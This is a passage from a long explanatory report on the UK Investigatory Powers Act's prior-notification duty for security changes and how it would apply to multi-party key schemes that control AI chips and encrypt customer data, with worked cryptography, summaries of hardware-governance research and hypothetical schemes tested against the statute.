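# Prior notification duties for security changes under the UK Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024, and what they mean for shared control of AI compute

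## UK lawful access law and the question about shared keys

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 (the 2016 Act) is the main British law on interception, communications data and hacking by the state. It lets police forces and intelligence agencies obtain people's communications, and requires companies that carry or store them to help. Parliament amended the Act in 2024, and since 20 June 2025 the Home Secretary, the minister in charge of policing and domestic security, has been able to order certain companies to give advance notice of technical changes that would weaken their ability to help.

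A British cloud company that rents out AI chips might plan to put them under joint control, so that a large computing job starts only when three of five independent keyholders approve it. It might also lock its customers' data behind the same keys, so that its own staff can no longer read the data. If the company helped the police with a warrant some years ago, does it have to tell the Home Secretary about the plan before carrying it out? If it does, can the Home Secretary do anything about the plan?

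The Home Office's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016 Consultation* (2023), in which ministers first proposed the duty, does not mention AI hardware. It covers telecommunications and postal operators and was prompted by concern about access to data. How the duty applies to a shared-key scheme therefore depends on definitions written for a different purpose, and may differ between a scheme that controls which jobs run and one that also controls who can read the data.

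### Warrants, assistance and notices

The 2016 Act separates permission to carry out surveillance from the practical means of doing it. Permission comes from a warrant or an authorisation. The Home Office's *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) set out who grants it, which depends on the power and on the body using it. An interception warrant needs approval from a Secretary of State (a senior cabinet minister) and a judge. A police force that wants to hack a device, which the Act calls "equipment interference", needs approval from a chief constable and a judge. If the target is a member of Parliament or of another relevant legislature, the Prime Minister normally has to approve as well.

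Operators must assist with warrants, and notices exist to make sure that they keep the means to do so. The Home Office argued in its consultation paper that, in many cases, operators could not practicably carry out a warrant without the capabilities that notices secure. A notice alone does not give access to any data. For example, a notice might oblige a company to build a tool for copying a named customer's messages, but the company would not use it until a warrant arrived.

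There are now four kinds of notice. A data retention notice requires an operator to store specified communications data, meaning the who, when, where and how of a communication but not its content. A technical capability notice, under section 253 of the 2016 Act, requires an operator to build or keep the ability to assist with warrants, which can include removing encryption. A national security notice, under section 252, requires an operator in the UK to take specified steps that the Secretary of State considers necessary in the interests of national security. A notification notice, under the new section 258A, requires an operator to tell the Home Secretary about specified changes to its services or systems before making them.

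Data retention, technical capability and national security notices must pass a "double lock", in which the Secretary of State decides to give the notice and a judge must approve the decision before it takes effect. Notices under section 258A, which the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 inserted, do not need a judge's approval. The Secretary of State must consult the operator, consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and weigh its likely benefits, the number of users, the cost and any other effect on the operator.

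That lighter procedure makes sense if a notification notice only requires reporting, but it seems less adequate if the report mainly serves to prompt one of the heavier notices. A heavier notice would still need separate approval from a judge.

### Who decides and who checks

The statute gives its powers to "the Secretary of State", which for notices ordinarily means the Home Secretary, currently Shabana Mahmood. She gave evidence to the Home Affairs Committee on 15 September (*Oral evidence*, 2026), after the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, reappointed her.

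The judges in the double lock are the Judicial Commissioners. The Prime Minister appoints them from people who hold or have held high judicial office, most recently Lady Dorrian and Lady Stacey, according to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, or IPCO (2025). The Investigatory Powers Commissioner leads them and oversees how more than 600 public authorities use covert powers. Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge, has held the post since 2019 and began a third three-year term in October 2025, as the government announced in *Sir Brian Leveson appointed for a third term* (2025). He became Lord Leveson in August 2026.

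The Technical Advisory Board considers a notice only if the operator objects to it. An operator that receives a retention, technical capability or national security notice has 28 days to ask the Secretary of State to review it. The Board then considers the technical requirements and the cost to the operator, while a Judicial Commissioner considers whether the notice is proportionate. At the time of the Home Office's (2023) consultation response, half of the Board's ordinary members came from the companies that can receive notices and half from the agencies that can apply for warrants, with an independent chair and two more independent members. The review procedure does not cover notification notices, so a company that objects to one cannot take it to the Board.

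A company that receives a notification notice can go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court for complaints about surveillance powers, because the 2024 Act extended the Tribunal's jurisdiction to these notices. The Tribunal does much of its work in private. In a judgment of 19 November 2026 on claims by Apple and several campaigners, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) described a hearing in three parts: one open to the public, one without the campaigners, and one that excluded Apple too. Counsel to the Tribunal argued for the absent parties' interests. The judges issued three judgments, one for each part, and published one of them, which confirmed that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice (Martin, 2026). Until then, the government had refused to acknowledge the notice for almost two years. Recipients may not disclose a notice without permission,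 and Home Office policy is to neither confirm nor deny that any notice exists, so outsiders can seldom tell which companies have received one.

### Why ministers wanted to hear in advance

The government was worried because companies were keeping more data overseas and because a service that looks like one product to a British customer might belong to several legal entities in different countries. The Home Office complained that this made it hard to work out which entity should receive a notice.

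Companies were also redesigning services so that they could no longer read what their customers stored. Apple's Advanced Data Protection is the best-known case. Martin explains that when the feature is on, users' own devices generate and hold the encryption keys for their iCloud accounts. Apple never has the keys, so it cannot open the accounts even when it receives a lawful request. A warrant remains valid after such a change, but the company can't hand over anything in readable form. If investigators learn of the change only when customers do, they have no time to prepare.

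Investigators would face much the same problem if a cloud company locked customer data with keys held by five outside parties instead of by the customer.

Regulations from 2018 already allowed a technical capability notice to include a duty to give warning. The Home Office proposed making this duty separate, so that the Home Secretary could impose it on a company without first making the case for a full technical capability notice. In its response, the Home Office predicted that the duty would apply to a relatively small number of companies, those that already routinely provide lawful access.

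Suella Braverman, then Home Secretary, argued in a foreword to the same response that people who answer to voters should make decisions about access to data, and that ministers' options should never be "vetoed by foreign executives". Companies and campaigners feared that the Home Office would be able to veto engineers' decisions.

### From consultation to law

The consultation ran from 5 June to 31 July 2023 and drew 301 responses. Members of the public sent 289 of them, mostly through a campaign by the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation. They wrote mainly about end-to-end encryption, which the consultation paper had no questions about. Only three telecommunications operators replied, so the total is weak evidence of how the affected companies saw the proposal, although the notification duty attracted more direct comment than any other part of the paper. The government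 published its response on 7 November 2023. It dropped the ideas of making operators cooperate while the Home Office prepares a notice and fining them for disobeying one, but kept the duty to notify.

The amending Act became law when it received Royal Assent on 25 April 2024. Its provisions on notices then took effect at different times.

| Section of the 2024 Act | What it does | In force from |
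|---|---|---|
| 18 | Bars an operator from making changes that would harm its ability to assist while a review of another type of notice is under way | 20 June 2025 |
| 19 | Adjusts the definition of a telecommunications operator | 14 October 2024 |
| 20 | Makes the three older kinds of notice subject to renewal every two years | 14 October 2024 |
| 21 | Creates the notification notice by adding section 258A to the 2016 Act | 20 June 2025 |

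Sections 19 and 20 came into force with most of the rest of the Act, under the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 (Commencement No. 1 and Transitional Provisions) Regulations 2024. For technical capability and national security notices already in force, those regulations started the two-year period on 14 October 2024, so the first renewals fell due in October 2026.

In *Implementation of the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, the security minister explained the delay to sections 18 and 21 by telling Parliament that some of the provisions on notices would wait until the Home Office had consulted on the detailed rules (Jarvis, 2024). Section 21 could hardly have worked sooner, because a notification notice can cover only the kinds of change that regulations specify, and in October 2024 the regulations were still a draft. That second consultation closed on 6 January 2025. Ministers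 laid the regulations before Parliament on 31 March, together with eight codes of practice, including the Notices Code, the Home Office's statutory guidance on how the system of notices should run. Both Houses approved them. They came into force on 6 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of technology regulation. The Home Secretary could give the first notification notice two weeks later.

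Apple brought its first claim in early 2025, before sections 18 and 21 came into force. The claim may help explain technical capability notices, but it cannot show how a notification notice works in practice.

### Learning, delaying, forbidding and deterring

Arguments about section 258A tend to centre on the word "veto", which conflates four things a state might do about a planned change: learn of it, delay it, forbid it, or deter a company from designing it at all. These can occur separately. A government can learn of a plan and let it go ahead. It can also forbid something it had no warning of, by giving a technical capability notice after a product has launched.

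Section 258A directly provides for the government to learn of changes in advance. An operator under a notification notice must report a specified change "a reasonable time before" making it. The Home Office said the purpose was to give the police and other agencies time to adjust and to soften the effects where they can. The warning has some value to them even if the change goes ahead as planned.

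Under section 258A, a company must report a change a reasonable time ahead, so if it reports late, it must delay switching on a system that its engineers have already finished. But the section sets no number of days and does not make the company wait for an answer. The Home Secretary can ask a court for an injunction to enforce the duty, so a judge could presumably hold up a change the company had failed to report. Section 18 provides a firmer way to stop changes, but it applies only where the operator has received a different kind of notice and has asked for a review of it.

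The notification duty in section 258A includes no power to refuse a change. This is consistent with the Home Office's response, which said the duty is "not intended as an approval mechanism" and will not allow the Secretary of State to prevent a change. The response added that the duty would not remove the need for another kind of notice in some circumstances. A technical capability notice can oblige a company to keep an ability that its planned change would destroy, which comes close to prohibiting the change. Any power to forbid a shared-key scheme therefore has to come from elsewhere in the 2016 Act, with a Judicial Commissioner's approval. The notification notice matters because the Home Secretary can learn from it when to use that power.

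Deterrence can happen without an order. A company expects that reporting a plan will lead to a technical capability notice, or to months of difficult meetings, so it shelves the plan or never draws it up. Deterrence is the hardest of the four to establish from outside. A company under a notice is not allowed to reveal it, and a design that nobody proposed leaves no trace, so a lack of public examples is weak evidence either way. A deterred company might also change its plan instead of abandoning it. The cloud company with the five keyholders, for example, might go ahead with joint control over which jobs its chips run but quietly keep for itself a key to its customers' data.

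## How multi-party key schemes for AI compute work

Under a multi-party key scheme, computing hardware runs, or data is unlocked, only when a set number of independent keyholders agree. For AI, the hardware is usually the large stocks of specialised chips that companies use to train and run advanced models. A company that owns these chips can currently decide alone what to run on them.

### Why people propose sharing control

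*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a "start switch" for risky AI jobs that several parties would control together. Chips would begin a job only after every party had signed it cryptographically. The parties might include regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The paper calls the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. It compares the switch to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, which it says several authorised people must open together.

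Proposers of multi-party key schemes want to prevent different abuses. One is a company in a hurry training a dangerous model without asking anyone. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns, among other things, that AI could concentrate power in a few hands, for instance by helping autocratic governments to watch their citizens. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is mainly concerned with rival states and suggests that chips could require several states' approval before a large training run. Requiring several keys also guards against theft, because a thief could not authorise the chips by stealing just one.

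Sharing control makes it harder for anyone to act alone, but Sastry and colleagues saw a serious drawback in giving every party a veto. Well-meant vetoes have blocked useful projects in other fields. The signatories would also need to know enough about a job to judge it, and the details may be trade secrets.

A keyholder's power to block a training run depends on how many keyholders must approve it. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), every party must approve a large training run, so any one of them could block it. If three signatures out of five are enough, a single keyholder who is obstructive, bribed or unavailable can't block the run.

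### Signatures and split keys

A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. Anyone with the public key can check that a message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it since. A chip can therefore check an approval without storing any secret.

In a multisignature scheme, each of the five keyholders has a separate private key. The operator sends them a description of the job, and those who agree sign it. The chip starts the job once it counts three valid signatures. The signatures also record who approved each job.

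A threshold signature gets the same result from a single private key that exists only in pieces. Any three keyholders can run a joint calculation that produces one ordinary signature, without anyone putting the whole key together. Cryptocurrency systems widely use the technique, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). The chip checks only one signature, but that signature usually doesn't show which three keyholders took part.

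Signatures can control whether a job starts, but an operator needs encryption to hide data. The decryption key is also a long number, and secret sharing splits it among several people. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979, and a simplified version fits on a page.

Suppose the key is 7, and all arithmetic wraps around at 17, so that 17 counts as 0 and 18 as 1. Whoever sets up the scheme picks two more numbers at random, say 4 and 2, and uses all three to define a curve, 7 + 4x + 2x². Each keyholder receives one point on the curve. At x = 1 its value is 13, and at x = 2 its value is 23, which wraps around to 6.

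| Keyholder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 13 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three keyholders can calculate its value at x = 0, which is the key. Keyholders 1, 2 and 3 take three times share 1, subtract three times share 2 and add share 3. That gives 39 − 18 + 3 = 24, or 7 on the clock.

Keyholders 1 and 2 can together calculate 39 − 18 = 21, which wraps around to 4, so they know the key is 4 plus keyholder 3's number. But that number could be anything from 0 to 16, so the key could be too, and they have learned nothing about it. Real keys are much longer, so guessing one is not feasible.

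In plain secret sharing, once three people have combined their shares, whoever combined them has the complete key and can keep a copy. Threshold signatures avoid this weakness. A designer using plain secret sharing can limit the damage by using a different key for each customer or file, or by combining the shares only inside a sealed part of a processor.

### Who can unlock and who can block

Five keyholders can form ten groups of three, and any of these groups can unlock. Blocking takes three refusals, because if only two people refuse, the other three can still unlock.

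Suppose that two of the five keyholders are in the UK and three are abroad. Three of the ten groups contain both UK keyholders, six contain one of them, and one is entirely foreign. If the British government could make both UK keyholders sign, it would still need one foreign keyholder to sign too. If it could make both refuse, the three foreign keyholders could still act without them, but only if all three agreed, so each would have a veto that none of them had before.

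Moving the threshold by one changes this.

| Signatures needed, out of five | Smallest groups that can unlock | Refusals that block | What two UK keyholders can do by themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 4 | Unlock |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | Neither unlock nor block |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | Block |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Block |

If a job needs approval from three of five keyholders, a government must have three of them within its reach either to force a job through or to stop one. To keep any single state from having that power, a designer would put at most two keyholders in any country. These counts assume that the keyholders are independent. If two of them belong to the same corporate group, or store their keys with the same supplier, one order might reach both.

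### Where the lock sits

The signatures have an effect only if some part of the system won't run without them. The simplest place for that check is the software a cloud company already uses to assign jobs to machines. Sastry and colleagues note that many cloud providers run similar software. A check there needs no new chips, but the company's own engineers could remove it in an afternoon. Most of the research is about making the check harder to remove.

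Firmware is the low-level code that controls a device. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a firmware update that stops an AI chip from working without a current licence. The licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. An example in the paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about six days on a chip that runs at two billion cycles a second. The chip checks the signature, records the licence number so nobody can reuse the file, and counts down the cycles. When the count reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

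Petrie suggested that a licence might need signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two thirds. Nvidia's public documents implied that its H100 chip already had the most important security features for this. A proof of concept was estimated to take three months' work, and a sturdier version six. Someone with good laboratory equipment might still defeat the check by tampering with the chip. It would be easier to change the firmware, since the chip accepts any version that the manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer, or a thief with its signing key, could issue a version that does not require the regulators' signatures.

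Petrie and colleagues propose sealing a second, smaller processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, in work commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could inspect, encrypt or block them. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys and could also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the chip.

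The power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), proposes that the device accept a change of rules only if enough of the stakeholders named in advance have authorised it. This closes the gap in the firmware design, because the manufacturer could no longer rewrite the lock alone. Under this scheme, a vote on an update may matter more than a vote on any job, since an update could change who votes next time.

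*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the lock across the chip, because a sealed box is a single target. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control an essential operation, such as addition or data routing. Each block generates a random number, the authoriser signs a licence for that number, and the block works until its allowance runs out. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

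Petrie recommended a quorum of independent parties to guard the signing key against theft, but left multi-party approval of chip use to future work. In this design, the chips would stop permanently if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing key. The same would happen in a three-of-five scheme if any three keyholders lost their keys and had no backups.

In all these designs, whoever can sign licences has the real authority over the chips, as *Resourced Authority* (2026) says. *Resourced Authority* lists a threshold of representatives, a regulator and an escrow arrangement as possible holders of the signing key. It also separates issuing licences, which is slow, from running a model, which is fast, so that the model can answer users without waiting for a vote.

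### What engineers have built

Nobody had built a prototype of multiparty control over training runs by April 2026, when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms. Ansari graded multiparty control "speculative", the lowest of four grades, and put off-switches built into chips one grade higher, as needing research and development. The unsolved problems included how to manage the keys, who chooses the signatories and what happens when one of them doesn't respond. The cryptography is mature by comparison, and the difficulty is connecting it to large clusters of chips and to institutions that people trust.

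Several of the parts exist separately. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) built a gate that sits between a processor and an AI accelerator on a small reprogrammable chip. A separate board approves each job and seals it cryptographically, and the gate lets the job through only if it is complete, unaltered and new. In tests with a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that were altered or repeated. It delayed the start of each job by about ten microseconds.

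Those figures show that a hardware check on individual jobs can be quick and reliable, but the jobs are tiny. Each is one matrix multiplication, and a single pass through the model needs 210 of them. There is also only one approving authority. That board could presumably wait for three signatures before sealing a job, though El-Hadedy did not test this. The gate controls what the accelerator does but does not protect the data in memory, so it does not change who can read the results.

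EigenAI, a platform for checking that an AI model really produced a given answer, uses a shared key to protect data instead. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the company running the model encrypts each request and answer and publishes the encrypted record. If someone disputes an answer, verifiers rerun the request inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to see into. The decryption key exists as shares on several servers, which release them only after the sealed area proves that it is running approved code. Anyone with too few shares learns nothing useful. The company running the model handles each request in readable form before encrypting the record, so the shared key protects the published records but not the live service.

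The guarantee processor has got as far as an early prototype, which its developers demonstrated in November 2024, according to the newsletter article *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*. A version built into the chips would take years to have an effect. Petrie and Aarne estimated 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work until the new chips displace older ones in frontier AI development.

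Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, opposed putting kill switches in them. In comments published by Wccftech, the company also said that neither it nor any remote actor can disable its chips. It now sells software that tracks where chips are, which Tom's Hardware described as strictly observational. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that cloud providers outside the US that rent out its data-centre chips must use the software. This would include British providers. So a chip designer can impose a technical condition on data centres in other countries, although this one comes from a single company and does not stop any job from running.

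### Schemes A, B and C

Three invented schemes make it possible to test the 2016 Act against these designs.

- **Scheme A:** A UK cloud operator's chips start large AI jobs only when three of five keyholders sign. The operator can read stored data and traffic as before.
- **Scheme B:** This works as Scheme A does, but the operator also encrypts prompts, outputs and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that only three of five keyholders together can unlock them.
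- **Scheme C:** A foreign chip designer builds the lock into its chips, and a separate keyholder body runs it. The UK data centre using the chips has never assisted with a warrant.

| Scheme | Stage | Who can start a large job | Who can stop one | Who can read data or hand it over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Before | The operator | The operator | The operator |
| A | After | The operator, once three of five keyholders sign | The operator, or any three keyholders by refusing to sign | The operator |
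| B | Before | The operator | The operator | The operator |
| B | After | The operator, once three of five keyholders sign | The operator, or any three keyholders by refusing to sign | Three of five keyholders together; the operator has only encrypted copies |
| C | Before | The data centre | The data centre | The data centre |
| C | After | The data centre, once the keyholder body approves | The data centre, or the keyholder body by refusing approval | The data centre, unless the lock also encrypts data |

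The keyholders can block a job only before it starts. To halt a running job, they would need licences that expire, as in the firmware and security-block designs. The operator can halt a job at any time by turning off the power.

The main practical difference between Schemes A and B is how they handle requests for data. Suppose the police have a warrant for one customer's prompts. Under Scheme A, the operator can copy them from its own systems, as it would have done before, without telling the five keyholders. Under Scheme B, the operator can hand over the files, but nobody can read them until three keyholders help. Since section 258A concerns an operator's ability to assist, this difference is likely to matter more than who controls the start switch.

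Scheme B is also harder to run. A model cannot ordinarily work on encrypted prompts, so something has to decrypt them first. Some mathematical methods keep data hidden throughout, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that one leading system takes about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word) with a fairly small model. Trusted execution environments slow a model down by less than 7 percent, so a practical Scheme B would almost certainly use them. Current hardware can protect at least the model weights, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

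The keyholders could not vote on every prompt either, so their servers would have to release key shares automatically to any sealed area running approved code, much as EigenAI's do. Whoever approves the code would then matter as much as the keyholders, because a version that secretly saved a readable copy would defeat the encryption without anyone stealing a key share. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the hardware vendor usually approves the code for such sealed areas, though it may be possible to transfer that role to someone else. A careful designer would require the same three-of-five vote to approve code.

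Scheme C takes these choices away from the data centre operator, which only buys and installs the chips. The designer abroad decides how the lock works, and the keyholder body decides when it opens. The operator's own engineers may have no means of removing it. If officials wanted a different design, the designer would have to make the change, and it may have no staff in Britain.

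## Which companies can be given a notification notice

Section 258A allows the Home Secretary to give a notification notice only to a "relevant operator", meaning a postal or telecommunications operator, or someone planning to become one, that has at some point assisted under the 2016 Act. Regulations also exempt changes by operators that serve no more than 10,000 people. The legal definition of "telecommunications operator" extends so far beyond phone companies that a company's record of assistance and number of users matter more than whether it fits the definition.

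### What makes a company a telecommunications operator

Section 261, in the part of the 2016 Act headed *Miscellaneous and general provisions*, requires some connection with the UK. A person is a telecommunications operator if they do any of the following:

- offer or provide a telecommunications service to people in the UK
- control or provide a telecommunication system that is at least partly in the UK, or under control from the UK
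- control or provide a system entirely outside the UK that another person uses to offer or provide such a service to people in the UK

A telecommunication system exists to help transmit communications by electrical or electromagnetic means. Communications include data of any kind, as well as signals that pass between machines or operate equipment. A signal from a server that starts a job on a chip is therefore a communication, even though it doesn't pass between people.

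A telecommunications service gives people access to a telecommunication system and the facilities to use it. The term also covers any service that helps people create, manage or store communications that may travel over such a system, so a company that stores email can qualify even if it owns no cables. The Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025), the Notices Code, says the definitions are intentionally broad so that they stay relevant to new technologies. It lists web-based email, messaging apps and cloud-based services as covered.

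Hotels and airport lounges may be operators too, if they give guests access to communications. Apps and websites count only so far as they provide a telecommunications service, but little is needed to qualify. In one of the Code's examples, a car hire company provides such a service because its customers book through an online form.

The service does not have to be open to the public, and the Act has a separate term for services that are. Read literally, section 261 treats any British organisation that runs its own office network as an operator, though a court might well be reluctant to accept that reading.

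When the Home Office consulted on its codes of practice in late 2024, some respondents called the definition of an operator too broad and others too narrow. The department said it preferred to give further help case by case. The Notices Code's chapter on definitions does not mention AI services or data centres, so their status depends on the general wording.

### Systems run from abroad

Section 19 of the 2024 Act added the category for systems entirely outside the UK. The Home Office had said in 2023 that operators must not be able to "structure their way out" of their obligations. Suppose a group's Irish company signs up British users while its American company runs the servers in Virginia. Before the amendment, the American company could have argued that it was not an operator, because it has no system in the UK and no British customers of its own. Under the new wording it is an operator,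 because the Irish company uses the American company's system to serve people in the UK.

The Home Office (2023) told a House of Lords committee in a memorandum that the change would cover large companies "in their totality" and spare officials from having to understand complex corporate structures. The *Explanatory Notes* to the 2024 Act say the change was made out of "an abundance of caution" and was not meant to bring in additional companies.

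techUK (2024), a trade association with more than 1,000 members, did not accept this. It told MPs that the change would assert British jurisdiction over more overseas entities and weaken the need for a link with the UK. It asked for confirmation that overseas firms would be out of scope for services they do not offer to UK consumers. Section 19 contains no such limit.

The wording seems to support techUK's reading. The new category refers to "another person", which need not be a company in the same group. An American cloud company that rents servers to an unrelated chatbot business with British users appears to qualify, although it could cite the Home Office's assurances.

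Section 19 also lets the Home Secretary give a technical capability notice to one company about another company's capability. Section 258A has no matching provision. It covers the operator's own proposals to change services it offers or provides and systems it controls or provides. A cloud group might therefore put its AI chips into a new subsidiary that has never assisted with a warrant. A notice to the parent company would cover those chips only if the parent controlled or provided the system. Many parents would, so the gap may be small in practice.

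### The record of assistance

A telecommunications operator can receive a notification notice only if it "provides (or has provided)" assistance in relation to a warrant, authorisation or notice under the 2016 Act. Help under earlier surveillance laws does not count, but section 258A sets no minimum amount of help and no time limit. Authorisations include those that police forces use to obtain communications data, such as the name behind an account. A company that answered a single such request several years ago therefore meets the condition.

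Official descriptions of the duty are narrower than the definition. According to the *Explanatory Notes*, the duty is meant for operators that "currently" assist and whose help has significant operational value. The Notices Code refers to an operator that discloses, or may be expected to disclose, data of significant operational value. The Home Secretary must have regard to the Code, so a company that had answered one trivial request could argue that a notice was unjustified, although the company would still meet the definition.

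According to the Code, a company is unlikely to need a notification notice if it is already under a technical capability or national security notice that requires it to report changes. The Home Office memorandum says the new duty was meant for operators that may give lawful access but have not received any notice. Notification notices are therefore most likely to go to companies that investigators use regularly but that have never received either of the other notices.

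A company that has never answered a request for assistance from the authorities can't be given a notification notice, however many users it has. A start-up could therefore build an AI cloud around shared keys, launch it and sign up customers without having to warn the Home Secretary. It could be given a notice after answering its first request, but the notice would cover only changes it was proposing to make, not the shared keys already in place.

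Investigators could end a newcomer's exemption by sending the company a request, but they would need a real investigation to justify the request. The Home Secretary could also use a technical capability notice, which does not depend on earlier assistance.

### Companies that are not yet operators

Section 258A also covers a person "proposing to become" an operator, but only if that person has already assisted under the 2016 Act. Few people do so before they become operators, so the section would rarely apply to a start-up before it launches. A rare example would be a company that assisted under the Act while running a messaging service, closed the service and now plans another.

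The same phrase has more effect in *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018*, because a technical capability notice has no assistance condition. The regulations exclude anyone who provides telecommunications services only as part of a banking, insurance, investment or similar business. Section 258A has no such exception. A bank with its own AI cluster might therefore have to report a change that a technical capability notice could not require it to undo.

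### The 10,000-person limit

*The Investigatory Powers (Codes of Practice, Review of Notices and Technical Advisory Board) Regulations 2025* provide that a change is not a relevant change if the operator making it does not serve, and does not intend to serve, more than 10,000 persons. Because this exclusion is part of the definition of a relevant change, a small company can still be a relevant operator. The Home Secretary could in principle give it a notice, but it would have nothing to report unless it later served, or intended to serve, more than 10,000 persons.

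The limit is based on everyone the operator serves, not only the users of the system it is changing. A phone company with millions of customers gets no exemption for an AI cluster that only 50 of them use. The regulation also does not mention the UK, so a company with 500 British users and 50,000 elsewhere is over the limit.

The regulations do not settle whom to count when a company rents out AI chips, and the answer could decide whether a specialist AI cloud firm has to report anything. In British legislation a "person" normally includes a company. A specialist firm might have 300 business customers, whose products reach millions of people. If only the customers count, all the firm's changes are exempt, but if it also provides a service to its customers' users, it is far over the limit.

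The Notices Code calls the exempt operators small companies. That description fits a firm with few users better than a firm with a few very large customers. CCIA (2025), an international technology trade association, asked for a broader minimum threshold for notification notices while the rules were in draft.

### Five bodies tested

The table applies these rules to five bodies that might be involved in a shared-key scheme.

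| Body | Is it a telecommunications operator? | Has it assisted under the 2016 Act? | Does it serve more than 10,000 persons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud operator renting out AI chips | Yes | Probably | Yes, unless it has only a few business customers |
| Company running a public chatbot | Very probably | Probably, unless it is new | Yes |
| Chip designer | Arguable | Probably not | Depends on its other services |
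| Keyholder body with no customers | Arguable | No, when it starts | No |
| Research supercomputer | Probably | Depends on who runs it | Depends on who runs it |

The cloud operator is the easiest case, because the Notices Code names cloud-based services. Section 261 also covers signals between a person and a thing, and a customer training a model sends data and instructions over a network and receives results. This weakens the argument the operator could make that renting out chips for calculation is a different business because the customer is not communicating with anyone. A data centre firm that supplies only floor space, power and cooling has a better argument for being outside the definition, though that argument weakens if the firm also provides the network connection.

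The chatbot company probably qualifies even if it only receives its users' messages and does not carry them to anyone else, because the car hire company in the Code also only receives its customers' bookings. Many chatbots also draft emails and store past conversations, which looks like helping people to create and store communications. A foreign company qualifies if it offers the chatbot to people in the UK.

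Whether the chip designer counts as an operator depends on what it does after the sale. A telecommunication system includes the apparatus in it, so a chip in a cloud company's server may be part of one. But selling a component is not obviously the same as providing the system. If it were, every manufacturer of network cable would be an operator. The argument for including the designer is stronger if the chips keep communicating with its systems. Nvidia's location software presumably sends signals from the British data centres that use it to a service Nvidia runs. A designer that issued licences over the internet would be sending signals that control equipment in the UK. Either arrangement could amount to controlling or providing a system that is partly in the UK.

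Even then, a designer that has never assisted under the Act can't be given a notification notice. Some designers also run online accounts for gamers or software developers and may have answered police requests about them. If so, a notice could cover the designer's telecommunications services and systems, but it would apply to the chip lock only if the lock was part of one of those services or systems.

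The keyholder body receives job descriptions and sends back signatures, which are probably communications because they help to switch equipment on. It is less clear that the body's signing server exists to transmit communications, because its main purpose is to decide whether to approve a job. This question may not matter for notification notices, because a new keyholder body has no record of assistance. Even after it had helped with a warrant, its changes would be exempt because it has no users. The exemption would not protect a bank or phone company that acted as a keyholder, because its other customers would count towards the 10,000-user threshold.

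A research supercomputer is used mainly for calculation, so it may not be a telecommunication system as a whole. The network through which researchers log in and store files very probably is one. The *Explanatory Notes* refer to public authorities acting as telecommunications operators, so a publicly owned body can be one. A stand-alone body with 2,000 researchers would have too few users to have any changes to report. If a university with 40,000 students and staff ran the same machine, its email service alone would put it over the user limit. The university may also have answered a police request about one of those email accounts.

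### Who could receive a notice under Schemes A, B and C

The UK cloud operator in Schemes A and B is a telecommunications operator, so it can receive a notification notice if it has ever assisted with a warrant or a request for communications data. Its best chance of avoiding the duty is to show that it serves only a few business customers. Eligibility is the same in both schemes because it depends on the company, not on what its keyholders can lock. The operator would be the one to report the plan, even if all five keyholders were outside the definition.

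Nobody in Scheme C is likely to qualify for a notice at the start. The UK data centre is probably a telecommunications operator, but it has never assisted with a warrant, so it does not meet the condition unless it has helped in some other way, such as by answering a request for communications data. The foreign chip designer may not be an operator and probably has no record of assistance. The keyholder body has no such record and, if it serves nobody else, could make only exempt changes.

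The data centre could be given a notice once it had answered its first request. If it later decided to install locked chips, that would be its own proposal, and a notice might require it to report the plan. But if the chips were already installed and the designer turned on the lock through a remote update, perhaps neither company would have to tell the Home Secretary, because the data centre would have proposed nothing and the designer might not be a relevant operator.

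## Which technical changes must be notified

An operator under a notification notice has to report a planned change only if the change fits the definition of a "relevant change" in regulations and the operator's own notice specifies it. Because the definition is public and the notices are secret, outsiders can work out the most a notice could cover, but not what any particular company has to report.

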